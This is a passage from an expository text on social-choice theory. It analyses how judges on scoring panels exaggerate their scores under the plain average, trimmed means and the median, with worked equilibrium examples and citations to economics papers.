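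Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, credit this argument to Marc Bilodeau, an economist studying taxes. Bilodeau (1994), in *Tax-Earmarking and Separate School Financing*, studied systems that force people to contribute to public goods but let them choose which ones, and applied the results to public and separate schools in Canada. If each taxpayer decides what share of their tax goes to separate schools, the overall share those schools receive is an average of the taxpayers' choices, weighted by how much each one pays. Bilodeau found that in a sizeable class of cases such a system has a unique equilibrium and that the result lies in the core, meaning that no group can arrange something better for all its members, given the contributions that the law requires.

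Moving weight from one judge to another doesn't change the final score if both judges are on the same side of it. For example, if half of Judge 4's weight in the running panel went to Judge 5, the final score would still be .40, because both judges report 1 anyway.

Tax systems also provide a little evidence that people give extreme reports. French firms must pay a training tax but may divide it among schools as they like. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give it all to one institution. This fits the theory, but a small firm may have other reasons, such as a connection with one school or a wish to avoid paperwork. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the firms' ideal divisions.

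### Very large panels

As a panel grows, the formula for the final score becomes simpler. Let F(y) be the share of judges with ideal scores up to y, and suppose the ideal scores are spread smoothly over the scale. In equilibrium, the judges above y report 1 and make up a share 1 − F(y) of the panel. The rest report 0, apart from perhaps one judge whose weight is now negligible. The average of these reports is simply the share of 1s, so

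y = 1 − F(y).

The left side rises with y and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution, the score that equals the proportion of judges who want a higher score. Renault and Trannoy proved that if ideal scores are independent random draws, the equilibrium score converges to this solution as the panel grows. They found the same limit when judges do not know one another's ideal scores.

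Suppose, for example, that low ideal scores are more common than high ones, with density 2(1 − y). Then F(y) = 2y − y², and the equation becomes

y = (1 − y)², or y² − 3y + 1 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about .382. Sincere scores would average .333. About 38 per cent of the judges report 1, and the rest report 0. Judges misreport by .27 on average, but upward and downward exaggeration mostly cancel, so the final score is only .05 too high.

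This is a good approximation even for small panels. If ten judges have ideal scores spread evenly according to the same density, four report 1 and six report 0, for a final score of .40. With a hundred judges, the score is .38.

The remaining error is upward because most of these judges want scores near the bottom of the scale and have little room to exaggerate downwards, while the minority who want a higher score can usually raise their reports a long way. Renault and Trannoy show that exaggeration pushes the score above the sincere average whenever the density of ideal scores falls steadily from 0 to 1, and below it whenever the density rises steadily. If ideal scores are spread uniformly, the equilibrium score equals the sincere average of .50, although the average judge still misreports by .25. Renault and Trannoy also prove that, for any distribution, the equilibrium score is within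 .25 of the sincere average. The gap reaches .25 if half the judges want 0 and the other half want .50, because the sincere average is then .25 and the equilibrium score is .50.

### Small gains and the cost of misreporting

On a panel of 100, no judge can move the average by more than .01. This limit doesn't guarantee that judges won't exaggerate, so a large panel alone doesn't make the average safe.

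Ehlers, Peters and Storcken formalized this idea in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness* (2004). They assume that a change of d in the final score changes a judge's satisfaction by at most K × d, for some fixed number K. A rule is threshold strategy-proof if, in a large enough panel, no judge can gain more than a limited amount by reporting something other than their ideal score. They proved that an anonymous rule has this property exactly when any single judge's influence shrinks to zero as the panel grows.

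The plain average passes because one judge can gain at most K/n. If K = 1 and the organisers don't mind gains of up to .01, a panel of 100 is large enough. Ehlers and colleagues also considered the lower bound on how many judges a rule needs. Among anonymous rules that follow a unanimous panel, the plain average is the only one that meets this bound when there are five or more judges.

On a single scale, the average does so well at limiting one judge's influence because it spreads that influence evenly. If all n judges report 0 and then switch to 1 one at a time, the final score must go from 0 to 1 in n steps, so at least one step must be 1/n or more. With the average, every step is exactly 1/n. The median stays at 0 until a majority has switched and then jumps to 1.

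So the median fails this test, even though it is strategy-proof for judges with single-peaked preferences, because the test also covers judges with other preferences. For example, a judge might most want a score of .90 but prefer 0 to .50. If half of the other judges report 0 and half report .50, this judge can change the final score from .50 to 0 by reporting 0 instead of .90, however large the panel is.

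Threshold strategy-proofness limits how much a judge can gain by misreporting, but not how far the judge misreports. On a panel of 100, a judge with an ideal score of .65 can raise the final score by only .0035 by reporting 1 instead of .65. Reporting 1 is still the best choice, because in the standard model it carries no greater penalty than reporting .65. The size of the panel affects how much the judge gains, but not which direction is better.

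The criterion also considers one judge at a time. With the density 2(1 − y), the final score is about .05 above the sincere average, and that gap does not close as the panel grows. Each judge's influence becomes negligible, but the number of judges who exaggerate grows as fast as that influence shrinks.

The objection becomes much stronger if judges dislike misreporting. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, model people who want a platform's overall verdict to be close to their own opinion but pay a price for stating an opinion they do not hold. For a panel with equal weights, each judge minimises

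½ (y − p)² + ½ c (s − p)²,

where c measures how much the judge minds misreporting. If c = 1, a report that is .10 away from the judge's ideal score hurts as much as a final score that is .10 away from it. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = p + (p − y)/(nc), which can also be written as

s − y = (1 + 1/(nc)) × (p − y).

Every judge exaggerates the distance between his or her ideal score and the final score by the same factor. If c = 2 on the running panel, the factor is 1.1, and the reports are .016, .126, .236, .676 and .896. Their average is .39, the same as if every judge had reported sincerely. The exaggerations cancel because every judge has the same c and no report hits the end of the scale. If Judge 5 minded misreporting half as much as the others, the final score would rise from .39 to .398.

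The factor depends on the product of n and c, so a larger panel does help once misreporting has a cost:

| Cost of misreporting (c) | Stretch with 5 judges | Stretch with 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| .01 | 21 | 2 |
| .0001 | 2,001 | 101 |

On a panel of 100, judges give the extreme reports of the standard model only if they care very little about honesty. On a panel of five, most reports are still at the ends of the scale when judges put a weight of .01 on honesty.

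The old halfpipe panels of five used the plain average, and one panel gave scores of 88, 87, 86, 86 and 87. If those were the judges' ideal scores and they didn't mind misreporting, in equilibrium three judges would report 100 and the other two reports would add up to 130, for a final score of 86. The judges would seem to disagree sharply even though their ideal scores were nearly the same. With c = 1, the same ideal scores would lead to reports of 88.24, 87.04, 85.84, 85.84 and 87.04. Halfpipe judges give whole numbers, and these reports round to the actual scores. These judges were therefore not exaggerating freely, but we can't tell from the scores whether they were sincere or were strategic and found misreporting moderately unpleasant.

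## What dropping extreme scores changes

When the stakes are high, organisers who worry about exaggeration often keep the average but drop the extreme scores, as figure skating does. Li and colleagues describe this as a patch that organisers prefer to replacing the average with the median. Louis and colleagues analysed the trimmed average as a game and concluded that, unless the trimming leaves only the median, judges have as much reason to exaggerate as before, even though a judge gains nothing by making a discarded score more extreme.

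### How far one judge can move a trimmed score

Take one judge on a panel of n, and put the other n − 1 reports in order from x(1) to x(n−1). If the trimming degree t is at least 1 and the judge reports s, then

final score = [s held within x(t) and x(n−t), plus x(t+1) + … + x(n−t−1)] / (n − 2t).

"Held within" means that a report below x(t) counts as x(t), and a report above x(n−t) counts as x(n−t). If s lies between these two numbers, the rule drops the t lowest and t highest of the other reports and averages s with the rest. If s is below x(t), the rule drops s instead of x(t), so x(t) counts. Likewise, if s is above x(n−t), the rule drops s and x(n−t) counts. For the median of an odd panel, the sum is empty, the divisor is 1, and the two limits are the middle values L and H from the proof that sincerity is best.

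Trimming limits the range in which changing a report changes the final score, but raises the report's weight inside that range from 1/n to 1/(n − 2t). On the panel with ideal scores .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85, suppose that everyone except Judge 4 is sincere. Under the Olympic mean, the final score is (s + .40)/3 when Judge 4's report s is between .05 and .85, so Judge 4 can produce any score from .15 to .417. Under the plain average, Judge 4's range is narrower, from .26 to .46.

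The width of the range is [x(n−t) − x(t)]/(n − 2t), so it depends on how much the other judges disagree. On the halfpipe sheet with scores of 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42, the judge who gave 56 could have moved the trimmed score only between 53.25 and 57.75, compared with 45.5 to 62.17 for a plain average. Trimming can also widen the range. If four judges on a panel of five report 0, 0, 1 and 1, the fifth can choose any score from .40 to .60 under the plain average, from .33 to .67 under the Olympic mean, and from 0 to 1 under the median.

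A dropped score still affects the result. The 42 on the halfpipe sheet had the same effect as a 53, the lowest of the other five scores. If that judge had given 60, the final score would have been 58.5 instead of 56.75.

A judge's best report follows from the formula. To get the ideal score p exactly, the judge needs a report of

(n − 2t) × p − [x(t+1) + … + x(n−t−1)].

If the report a judge needs is above x(n−t), any report from x(n−t) to 1 is equally good. If it is below x(t), any report from 0 to x(t) is equally good. Judge 4 would need 1.55, so every report from .85 to 1 gives the same panel score of .417. If the other four judges are sincere, Judge 5 already gives the highest report and gains nothing by raising it from .85 to 1. Judge 1 likewise has no reason to go below .05. Judges 2, 3 and 4, whose reports count, have a reason to exaggerate.

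### When only some judges exaggerate

The case for trimming is stronger if most judges are sincere. Hurley and Lior (2002), in *Combining expert judgment*, simulated a group that ranks alternatives, with some members voting strategically. Trimmed means compared favourably with other ways of combining the rankings. This evidence is limited because the simulation covered only one decision and used rankings instead of scores. Louis and colleagues also point out that the simulation assumes a probability of strategic voting. It therefore can't show whether trimming makes such voting more or less common.

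Even with a fixed number of strategic judges, the benefit depends on who they are. On the running panel, with everyone else sincere, the scores are:

| Judges who report 1 | Plain average | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | .39 | .35 | .25 |
| Judge 5 | .42 | .35 | .25 |
| Judge 4 | .46 | .417 | .25 |
| Judges 4 and 5 | .49 | .467 | .25 |

Judge 5 can't raise the Olympic mean by exaggerating, because it already drops Judge 5's score. Judge 4 can raise it by .067, almost as much as the .07 by which Judge 4 can raise the plain average. When both exaggerate, they raise the Olympic mean by .117 and the plain average by only .10, because trimming removes just one of their two 1s and the other has a weight of a third instead of a fifth.

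### Too many Nash equilibria

The formula also explains why Nash equilibrium predicts so little here. If four judges all report .60, the limits x(1) and x(4) are both .60, so the fifth judge cannot change the panel's score.

There are also less artificial equilibria. Suppose the five judges start with sincere reports and revise them in turn, and that a judge with several equally good reports picks the one closest to his or her ideal score. Judge 2 lowers .15 to .05, and the Olympic mean falls from .35 to .317. Judge 3 lowers .25 to .05, which brings the mean to exactly .25. Judge 4 then raises .65 to .85, which returns it to .317. The reports are now .05, .05, .05, .85 and .85, all within the range of the panel's sincere scores, and no judge can gain by a further change.

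If judges instead go to the end of the scale whenever several reports are equally good for them, the revisions continue until the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the score is .33. Which of the two endings occurs depends entirely on what judges do when they are indifferent, which the standard model does not specify. Moderate scores from a trimmed panel are therefore poor evidence that the judges were sincere.

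Two judges together can restart the process. From .05, .05, .05, .85 and .85, Judges 1 and 2 can both drop to 0. The rule discards one 0 but counts the other, so the score falls from .317 to .30, which both prefer. In general, if t judges leave a unanimous panel in the same direction, the score doesn't change because the rule drops all their reports, but t + 1 judges can move it. A unanimous report is therefore a strong equilibrium only if at most t judges want a lower score and at most t want a higher one. On the running panel, a unanimous .25 meets this condition under the median of five, but no unanimous report meets it under the Olympic mean.

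Louis and colleagues use strong equilibrium for this reason. They regard most of the other Nash equilibria as artefacts, because these require every judge to guess the same arbitrary score and those who dislike it to fail to act together. Some theorists object that strong equilibrium is too strict, since it counts any joint move a group could make, even one its own members would immediately abandon. A weaker concept, coalition-proof equilibrium, counts a joint move only if no smaller part of the group would then want to make a further move that meets the same test.

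In *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness*, Yamamura (2011) constructs a game with an outcome of 1 that neither of two voters can improve alone, although one wants 2 and the other wants 3. Together they can move the outcome to 2 or 3, but the voter who wanted the other number can then switch to it alone, and so on without end. The outcome of 1 is therefore coalition-proof but not a strong equilibrium.

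Trimmed panels avoid this problem. Yamamura proves that the two concepts coincide if a rule meets two conditions. First, a judge who can move the score from one value to another can also move it to any value in between. Second, each judge has one report that always pushes the score as low as that judge can, and another that always pushes it as high as that judge can. Trimmed means meet both conditions, with 0 and 1 as the two reports, so the predicted score is the same under either concept.

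The organisers could also change the rule to remove the unwanted equilibria. *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) describes mechanisms that take the plain average of the reports and convert it to a final score on a fixed, steadily rising scale. Every report then affects the result, as it does under the plain average. A scale that turns an average of .20 into .01, .40 into .333, .60 into .667 and .80 into .99 would give almost the same scores as strong equilibrium under the Olympic mean. On the running panel, reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 average .40 and become .333. But the scale would also distort honest scores, so a panel that unanimously reported .20 would receive a final score of .01.

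This method can't reproduce the ordinary median exactly, because its phantom votes must lie strictly inside the scale. Núñez and Xefteris (2017), in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, solve this by asking each judge for a range of acceptable scores. In the simplest version, every point in a judge's range gets one unit of support, and the final score is the point with half the total support on either side. If three judges have ideal scores of 0, .20 and 1, the first two approve everything up to 1/3, the third approves everything above it, and the score is 1/3 rather than the median, .20. With a different way of weighting the ranges, every Nash equilibrium gives the median judge's ideal score.

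### The score that no group can overturn

For the trimmed mean itself, Louis and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium on an odd panel gives the same final score:

y = median of p₁, …, pₙ, k(1), …, k(n−1), where k(j) = (j − t)/(n − 2t).

As in Moulin's theorem, k(j) is the score when j of the n judges report 1 and the rest report 0. The trimmed mean drops t of the 1s and t of the 0s, leaving j − t reports of 1 among the remaining n − 2t, so k(j) = (j − t)/(n − 2t). If this is below 0, k(j) is 0, and if it is above 1, k(j) is 1. With t = 0, the formula becomes j/n, as Renault and Trannoy found for the plain average.

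In one strong equilibrium, every judge whose ideal score is above y reports 1, and every judge whose ideal score is below y reports 0. If y is one of the phantoms, these reports alone produce a score of y. If y is a judge's ideal score, that judge can choose a report that brings the score to y. No group of judges can gain by departing from these reports, for the same reason as under the plain average.

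The theorem's other half is that no other score can result from a strong equilibrium. Suppose a strong equilibrium had a score x above y, and let i be the number of judges whose ideal score is y or less. Since y is the median of 2n − 1 numbers, at least n of them are no greater than y, so at least n − i of these are phantoms. If the i judges all reported 0, the score would be at most k(n − i), which is therefore no greater than y. By lowering their reports together by smaller amounts, they could reach any score between y and x, and all of them would prefer it to x. The same argument in reverse rules out a score below y. Yamamura proves the result for panels of any size and for every rule that meets the two conditions. The organiser's choice of trimming degree in effect sets the list of phantom votes.

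For the running panel and the second panel, with ideal scores of 0, 0, .30, .36 and 1, the formula gives these strategic scores:

| Rule | Phantom votes | Running panel, sincere | Running panel, strategic | Second panel, sincere | Second panel, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .20, .40, .60, .80 | .39 | .40 | .332 | .36 |
| Olympic mean | 0, .333, .667, 1 | .35 | .333 | .22 | .333 |
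| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | .25 | .25 | .30 | .30 |

On the running panel, judges submit 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 under both the plain average and the Olympic mean, so they misreport by the same amounts and trimming changes only how their reports are combined. On the second panel, trimming makes one judge exaggerate more. Under the plain average, the judge at .36 reports .80, which brings the result to exactly .36. Under the Olympic mean, the same judge has to report 1, and the result is still only .333 because the rule drops the other 1.

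The formula works the same way for even panels, such as the six judges in the halfpipe. With t = 1, the phantoms are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 on the halfpipe scale. If the scores on the sheet (42, 53, 56, 58, 60 and 60) were the judges' ideal scores, the judges would report 0, 0, 24, 100, 100 and 100 in equilibrium. The final score would be 56, compared with 56.75 under sincere scoring. As under the plain average, the final score would hardly change, but the individual scores would become useless.

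### Why trimming moves the score away from the middle

When judges report sincerely, trimming can move the score in either direction, as the second panel shows. Louis and colleagues prove that when judges report strategically, more trimming either leaves the score unchanged or moves it towards the median judge's ideal score and away from the middle of the scale. Their laboratory groups followed the same pattern.

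When judges split between two extreme scores, trimming weakens the smaller camp because it removes the same number of reports from each side. If three judges report 0 and two report 1, the Olympic mean drops one 0 and one 1, so the larger camp loses a third of its votes and the smaller camp loses half. More trimming weakens the smaller camp further, until under the median only the majority counts.

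The phantom votes give a proof. The distance of a phantom from the middle of the scale is

k(j) − ½ = (2j − n) / (2(n − 2t)),

until it reaches the end of the scale. A larger t makes the denominator smaller, so phantoms below .50 move down and phantoms above .50 move up. Suppose the score is y, below .50. At least n of the 2n − 1 numbers are then no greater than y. The ideal scores among them stay where they are and the phantoms among them can only fall, so the new median can't be above y. It can't fall below the median ideal score either, because the result always lies between that score and the middle of the scale.

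If four judges on a panel of five want a score of 0 and the fifth wants 1, the plain average gives .20 and the Olympic mean gives 0. Dropping one score at each end cannot change a five-judge panel's result by more than this, because no phantom moves by more than .20 between the two rules. Switching from the Olympic mean to the median can change the score by up to .333.

Louis and colleagues conclude that an organiser who wants moderate results may do best not to trim at all. This follows if "moderate" means close to the middle of the scale, but a panel that scores performances has no general reason to want .50. Suppose the judges' ideal scores for a very good run are .80, .85, .88, .90 and .95. With sincere reports, all three rules would give about .88. With strategic reports, the plain average gives .80, the Olympic mean gives .85, and the median gives .88. The plain average falls furthest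 because the judge at .80 can report a score far below his ideal, while the judges who want a higher result can report no more than 1. For this panel, trimming moves the score further from .50 and closer to the judges' sincere opinion.

### Trimming a large panel

On a very large panel, suppose the rule drops a share a of the reports at each end. A share 1 − F(y) of the judges want more than y and report 1. After trimming, the score is the proportion of 1s among the reports that are left:

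y = (1 − F(y) − a) / (1 − 2a).

Setting a = 0 gives Renault and Trannoy's equation for the plain average. With a = ¼ the rule is the interquartile mean, which Louis and colleagues note was used for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' reports. For the density 2(1 − y) from the plain-average example, the equation becomes

y = 2(1 − y)² − ½.

The solution is .349. About 42 per cent of the judges report 1, the rule drops 25 points of this share, and the remaining 17 or so make up 34.9 per cent of the half that counts. The same calculation for other amounts of trimming gives:

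| Share dropped at each end | Sincere score | Strategic score | Judges who want a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | .333 | .382 | 38% |
| 10% | .315 | .370 | 40% |
| 25% | .301 | .349 | 42% |
| 40% | .294 | .319 | 46% |
| All but the median | .293 | .293 | 50% |

The strategic score falls steadily towards the median, but the gap between strategic and sincere scores is about .05 in each of the first three rows, so trimming a quarter of the reports at each end barely narrows it. Judges also misreport slightly more with this trimming, by .28 on average compared with .27 under the plain average, because slightly more of them report 1, which for most of them is far from their ideal score.

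### Does every judge go to the extremes?

The 2019 working paper by Louis and colleagues also makes the overly strong claim that, in every strong equilibrium under any rule except the median, each judge who wants a lower score than the result reports 0 and each judge who wants a higher one reports 1.

Suppose a panel uses the Olympic mean and its judges have ideal scores of .05, .10, .12, .15 and .90. The formula gives a final score of .15. In one strong equilibrium, the first three judges report 0, the judge at .15 reports .45, and the judge at .90 reports any number from .45 up, including the sincere .90. The rule drops one 0 and the highest report, and the average of 0, 0 and .45 is .15. The judge at .15 gets exactly the score they want, and the three who want a lower score are already reporting 0. The judge at .90 wants a higher score but can't get it alone, because the rule drops any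 report above .45, and nobody else wants the score to rise.

The mistake is in the step of the proof where Louis and colleagues assume that if some judges want a lower score, at least one of their reports must count. This is true if there are more than t such judges, and then they all have to report 0. If there are t or fewer, the rule may drop all their reports, and any report low enough for the rule to drop has the same effect as 0. The same reasoning applies to judges who want a higher score. The running panel has three judges on one side and two on the other, so under the Olympic mean the claim holds and all five report extreme scores.

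The rest of the theorem is unaffected. There is always a strong equilibrium in which all judges polarize, except for a judge whose ideal score is the result, and the proof that the score is unique does not depend on which reports the judges choose. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris still write in the abstract of the journal version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), that voters polarize "for all but the most extreme levels of trimming". This is a reasonable description of most panels, but it does not hold for every judge in every strong equilibrium.

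The exception matters because trimming is supposed to restrain a single outlier. Under the plain average, the judge at .90 would report 1 and the other four would report 0, for a score of .20. Under the Olympic mean, the judge at .90 has no influence, and so has no reason to exaggerate and no particular reason to be sincere. The judge at .15, who would report 0 under the plain average, reports three times his or her ideal score under the Olympic mean to keep the result from falling below .15.

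A judge in this position also cannot always report sincerely without getting a worse result. On the panel that wanted between .80 and .95, only the judge at .80 wants a score below the Olympic mean of .85. The judge at .85 reports .55 and the other three report 1. The judge at .80 can report anything from 0 to .55 without changing the score, but a sincere .80 would raise it to .933, because the rule would then drop the .55 and count the .80.

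## Judges who do not know one another's preferences

The equilibria described so far suit judges who know one another's ideal scores, or who can keep revising their reports until nobody wants to change. Most real judges score a performance once, at the same time, and can only guess their colleagues' ideal scores. Economists analyse this situation with Bayesian equilibrium. Each judge knows his or her own ideal score but only the probabilities of each colleague's possible ideal scores. A judge's strategy is a plan that gives a report for every ideal score the judge might have. The plans form a Bayesian equilibrium if no judge can expect a better result by changing plans while the others keep theirs. Since judges choose their reports based on expectations, a judge may well regret a report after seeing the other scores.

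Under the median of an odd panel, judges with single-peaked preferences can do no better than score sincerely, whatever the others report, so it does not matter whether they know one another's preferences. The unwanted equilibria also remain, such as the one in which all five judges report .95. *On the implementation of the median* proposes a "value-based median" to remove them. This rule takes the median of the distinct scores, so five reports of .95 count once, and one dissenter has as much weight as the other four judges together. When ideal scores can fall anywhere on the scale, two sincere judges hardly ever give the same score, and the rule agrees with the ordinary median. On a whole-number scale like the halfpipe's, however, it would ignore repeated scores from judges who honestly agree. If three judges gave 90 and the others gave 50 and 60, the result would be 60 instead of 90.

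### Two cut-offs under the plain average

Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, assume that each judge's ideal score is an independent random draw, that each further step away from the ideal hurts a judge more than the last, and that a rise in the final score is worth more to a judge with a higher ideal. They prove that an equilibrium always exists. In every equilibrium, a judge reports 0 if the ideal score is at or below a lower cut-off, 1 if it is at or above an upper cut-off, and a score that rises with the ideal in between.

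Reports rise with a judge's ideal score because a judge with a higher ideal always gains more from pushing the average up, and so never reports a lower score than a judge with a lower ideal. The cut-offs exist because a judge whose ideal score is 0 or 1 can do no better than report it.

If a judge wants to minimise the expected squared distance between the final score and their ideal, their best report is still np − T, held within the scale. T is now the expected total of the other reports, because the judge does not know the actual total.

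Suppose that every ideal score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that each judge on a panel of five reports m on average. The best report is then 5p − 4m, which reaches 0 at an ideal score of .8m and 1 at .8m + .2. A share .8 − .8m of judges lie above the upper cut-off and report 1. The fifth of judges who lie between the cut-offs report .50 on average, which adds .1, so the average report is .9 − .8m. This must equal m, which makes m equal to .50. For a panel of any size, the best report is

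np − (n − 1)/2, or 0 if this is negative, or 1 if it is more than 1.

On a panel of five, judges with ideal scores below .4 report 0 and those above .6 report 1, so four in five report an extreme score. A judge with an ideal score of .45 reports .25. On a panel of n judges, a share 1/n have ideal scores between the cut-offs, so on average one judge reports a moderate score, whatever the panel's size.

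On the panel with ideal scores .05, .15, .25, .65 and .85, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the final score is .40, just as when the judges know one another's ideals. On a panel with ideal scores .05, .15, .25, .35 and .45, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 0 and .25, and the final score is .05. Each judge expected the other four reports to add up to 2, but they added up to .25 or less. If the judges had known one another's ideals, the judge at .45 would have reported 1, the judge at .35 would have reported .75, and the final score would have been .35.

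### Larger panels

Such accidents become rare as the panel grows, and so do moderate reports. Suppose the two cut-offs stayed some distance apart on a very large panel. A judge just above the lower one would report near 0, and a judge just below the upper one would report less than 1. The second judge has a clearly higher ideal score and so more to gain from raising the average. But raising a report from 0 to 1 moves the average by only 1/n, too little to remove that extra incentive, so the second judge would report 1. The cut-offs must therefore converge as the panel grows.

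The table shows this for the density 2(1 − y) from the earlier example, again with squared distances:

| Judges | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .295 | .495 | .369 |
| 20 | .360 | .410 | .379 |
| 100 | .378 | .388 | .381 |

As the panel grows, the expected score approaches .382, the same limit as for known preferences with the same density. Renault and Trannoy prove that the two limits are always equal, even when judges have unequal weights, provided that the largest weight shrinks to zero. A judge cares only about the combined effect of the other reports, which on a large panel can be predicted almost exactly even when the individual reports cannot.

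### When the judges roughly agree

It is unrealistic to assume that judges who have just watched the same run draw their ideal scores independently from the whole scale. Suppose that all five know the run is worth about .82, and that their ideal scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from .80 to .84. In one equilibrium, a judge with ideal score p reports 5p − 3.28, which exaggerates the distance from .82 fivefold. The reports then range from .72 to .92, so nobody uses the ends of the scale. The ends would also go unused with any other panel of up to nine judges.

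If the judges' ideal scores are .80, .81, .82, .83 and .84, they report .72, .77, .82, .87 and .92, and the final score is .82. If they knew one another's ideal scores, they would report 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the final score would be .80. Ignorance improves the score here because the judge at .80 doesn't know that the other four want a higher one.

The halfpipe scores of 88, 87, 86, 86 and 87 therefore fit free exaggeration better than the equilibrium with known preferences suggests. A judge who expected the others to average 86.8 and wanted a panel average of 87.04 would report 88, and one who wanted 86.64 would report 86. The two-point spread could come from ideal scores only 0.4 points apart.

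### Partial trimming

Louis and colleagues solved the trimmed mean only for judges who know one another's ideal scores, and in 2019 they called the literature on trimming and strategy scant. In 2026, Krumer and colleagues still called it theoretically unclear whether trimming reduces the bias of individual judges. The theoretical work they cite compares only the median and the plain average. Nobody seems to have published a general solution for the degrees of trimming between these two when judges do not know one another's preferences.

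Single cases can be calculated, however. Take the Olympic mean of five reports, with every ideal score from 0 to 1 equally likely and squared distances. A judge's report counts only if at least one colleague reports less and at least one reports more. If it does not count, small changes to it make no difference, so the judge should choose it on the assumption that it counts:

best report = 3p − (expected total of the two middle reports among the other four, if the judge's own report counts).

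Solving this numerically gives cut-offs of about .28 and .72. About 55 per cent of judges report 0 or 1, compared with 80 per cent under the plain average. A judge with an ideal score of .45 expects the two middle colleagues to total .96 and so reports .39. Under the plain average, the same judge would report .25. The average misreport is .14, compared with .20 under the plain average.

Judges exaggerate less under the trimmed mean than under the plain average for two reasons. First, each counted report has a weight of a third instead of a fifth, so a judge needs a smaller exaggeration to move the score by the same amount. Second, a judge who wants a low score knows that a low report will count only if another judge reports a score at least as low. In that case the other scores are probably low already, so the judge has less need to exaggerate.

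When judges do not know one another's ideals, the panel in the running example reports 0, 0, 0, .83 and 1 under the Olympic mean. The final score is .28, compared with .333 when they do know. This gives some theoretical support to the common belief that trimming restrains judges, at least for this panel size and distribution. The effect probably fades on large panels if the rule still drops only one report at each end, because judges who can predict the final score know which way to push it.

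More sincere reports do not always lead to better decisions, because trimming also discards information. Rosar (2007), in *Essays in mechanism design*, studied groups whose members have different relevant information and may disagree about what to do. Rosar concluded that the organiser should never disregard the most extreme positions, but should limit how much any one member can affect the decision.

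### Judges who hold different evidence

Some judges might prefer a different score if they knew their colleagues' signals. These are the judges whose γ, the weight on their own signal in the formula from Gershkov and colleagues, is below 1. Each judge sees only his or her own signal, so these judges have to report without knowing exactly which score they would prefer.

*Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* (Grüner and Kiel, 2004) compares the average and the median when each person has private information that mainly affects their own ideal but also affects everyone else's. The paper varies the degree of this interdependence, and its applications include voting rights in the council of the European Central Bank.

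Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, note that in Grüner and Kiel's equilibria under the average, each judge expects the final score to equal his or her ideal score, whatever signal the judge receives. However, the actual score varies more than it would if everyone reported truthfully.

With squared distances, symmetric signals and no limits on reports, each judge exaggerates the distance between the signal and its expected value by a factor of n × γ. With five judges, the factor is 5 if γ = 1, where judges care only about their own signals, and 3 if γ = .6. If the running panel's ideal scores are signals drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and γ = 1, the five reports are −1.75, −1.25, −.75, 1.25 and 2.25. The final score is −.05, lower than any judge wanted. At γ = 1/5 the factor is 1 and every judge reports sincerely,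 because they all want the average of the five signals, and sincere reports produce it.

The median is strategy-proof only when values are private, so the simple advice to judges no longer holds once γ is below 1. Suppose a judge has a signal of .80, every signal is equally likely, and γ = .2. Without further information, the judge expects the others' signals to average .50 and estimates the ideal score at .56. But the judge's report decides the result only if two colleagues are lower and two are higher. The lower two then average .40 and the higher two .90, so all four average .65, and both the ideal score and the equilibrium report are .68. Under the median, a judge therefore has to infer something about colleagues' signals from being decisive, as jurors do in Austen-Smith and Banks's argument.

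The next table compares the rules for five judges with evenly distributed signals. It gives the expected squared distance between the final score and a judge's ideal score, so lower is better. In the last two columns, the organisers limit reports to the best range centred on .50.

| γ | Median | Average, reports from 0 to 1 | Best permitted range | Average with that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0762 | .0773 | .22 to .78 | .0700 |
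| .6 | .0219 | .0241 | .20 to .80 | .0193 |
| .2 | .0038 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

When judges can report anything from 0 to 1, the median is slightly better if they care mostly about their own signals, and the average is better if they all want the same thing. When the organisers choose the range well, the average is better in every row. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, proves that if information is uniformly distributed and the organisers choose the permitted reports optimally, the average beats the median for any number of judges and any degree of interdependence. For large groups, the result extends to a general class of distributions.

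A narrower range helps because exaggerated reports make the final score swing too much. At γ = 1 and a range of .22 to .78, eight judges in nine still report one of the two limits, but each moves the average less than a report of 0 or 1 would. Organisers could also limit reports under the median. At γ = 1, a range of .35 to .65 lowers the median's figure from .0762 to .0720, still worse than the average's .0700.

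A sports federation would find the result hard to use. The best range depends on how signals are distributed, and a range that works well overall works badly for unusual performances. If all five judges thought a run deserved .95, a cap of .78 would keep them from giving that score. The federation could set a new range for each run only if it already knew roughly what the run was worth. Rosar also measures success by the judges' satisfaction, so one judge's wish to help a compatriot counts as much as another's wish to be accurate.

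The advice to narrow the range also assumes that judges are alike before they see the evidence. Rausser and colleagues study panels in which each judge's ideal score is the average of all the signals plus a personal bias that the others know about. One judge may be known to favour a candidate and another to oppose them. Each judge then exaggerates, both to push the score in their preferred direction and to cancel the exaggeration they expect from the others.

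Without limits on reports, the judges would keep exaggerating to offset one another. Suppose two judges have biases of +.05 and −.05. If the second is sincere, the first adds .10 to the true signal. The second then subtracts .20, the first adds .30, the second subtracts .40, and so on without end. In the equilibrium with limits, every judge except at most one sometimes wants to report a score beyond the scale and has to report its endpoint instead. Everyone then loses the information that would distinguish, say, a strong signal from a very strong one.

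Rausser and colleagues disagree with the advice to restrict reports. In the class of panels they could analyse most fully, limiting reports to a range narrower than that of the signals makes the judges worse off on the whole. Allowing a range wider than that of the signals makes no difference, because judges exaggerate more when they have more room.

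## Choosing a rule: sincere equivalents, efficiency and fairness

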